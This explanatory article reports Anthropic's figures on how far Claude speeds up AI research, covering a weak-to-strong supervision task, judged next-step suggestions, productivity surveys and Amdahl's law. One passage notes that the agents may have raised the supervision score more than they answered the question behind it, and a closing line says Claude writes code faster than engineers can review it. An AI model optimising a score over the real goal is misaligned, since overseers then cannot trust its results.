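Speeding up a given program is one of the easier parts of AI research to score. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score's floor is the weak supervisor's performance alone, and its ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, closing a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65%.

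Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 worth of computing and a combined 800 hours of work. If the two people each worked a 40-hour week, the agents spent about ten times as many hours. The agents devised every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy. The agents may have been better at raising this score than at answering the question behind it.

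Anthropic also tested models on smaller decisions, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

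These were all moments when the human choice was known to be poor. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, and Mythos Preview also won 20% of the second kind, it would beat the researcher about 42% of the time overall. That would be impressive for a task that depends so much on experience, but it wouldn't put the model ahead. The figures also depend on a judge from the same family of models.

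Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in models' ability to choose goals and problems. But it argues that big new ideas in AI are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, a model that can do this work would matter a great deal even if it never learned to pick good problems. Such a model would plausibly speed up research, since a researcher could run many more experiments with it. That doesn't establish that the model has surpassed the process that produced it, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

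### How much faster the whole process gets

Anthropic's figures for its overall work are less certain than its test scores. More than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 came from Claude. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is a count of lines and doesn't measure their value. In March 2026, the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because studies have found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

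All of these numbers come from the company that sells the models. It deserves some credit for publishing the reasons to discount the numbers, but outsiders can't check the underlying data.

There is also a simple reason why a huge gain on one task can produce a modest gain overall. Suppose a task takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast. The whole project then becomes

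1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half the time went into work that is now 52 times as fast, the project as a whole runs about 1.96 times as fast. Making that half instantaneous would only bring the figure to 2. If the fraction were 90%, a factor of 52 would speed up the project about 8.5 times.

| Share of the project that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 52 times as fast | Instantaneous |
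|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 3.78 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 8.52 | 10 |

Beyond a certain point, the number of kinds of work a model can take over matters far more than how much better it gets at those it already does. Some of the remaining work doesn't depend on skill. For example, a training run on a fixed number of chips takes the same amount of time whoever planned it.

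The process that trains the models also keeps changing. Once Claude writes most of the code for the next Claude, the base optimizer of the next model includes the current one, along with the engineers, the computers and the data. A new model could easily be better at engineering than the people who worked at Anthropic in 2021 and still be less capable than the combination of people and models that built it. To surpass that combination, it would have to do at least as well without the people. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that AI had not reached that point. By then, its engineers had found that Claude wrote code faster than people could review it.
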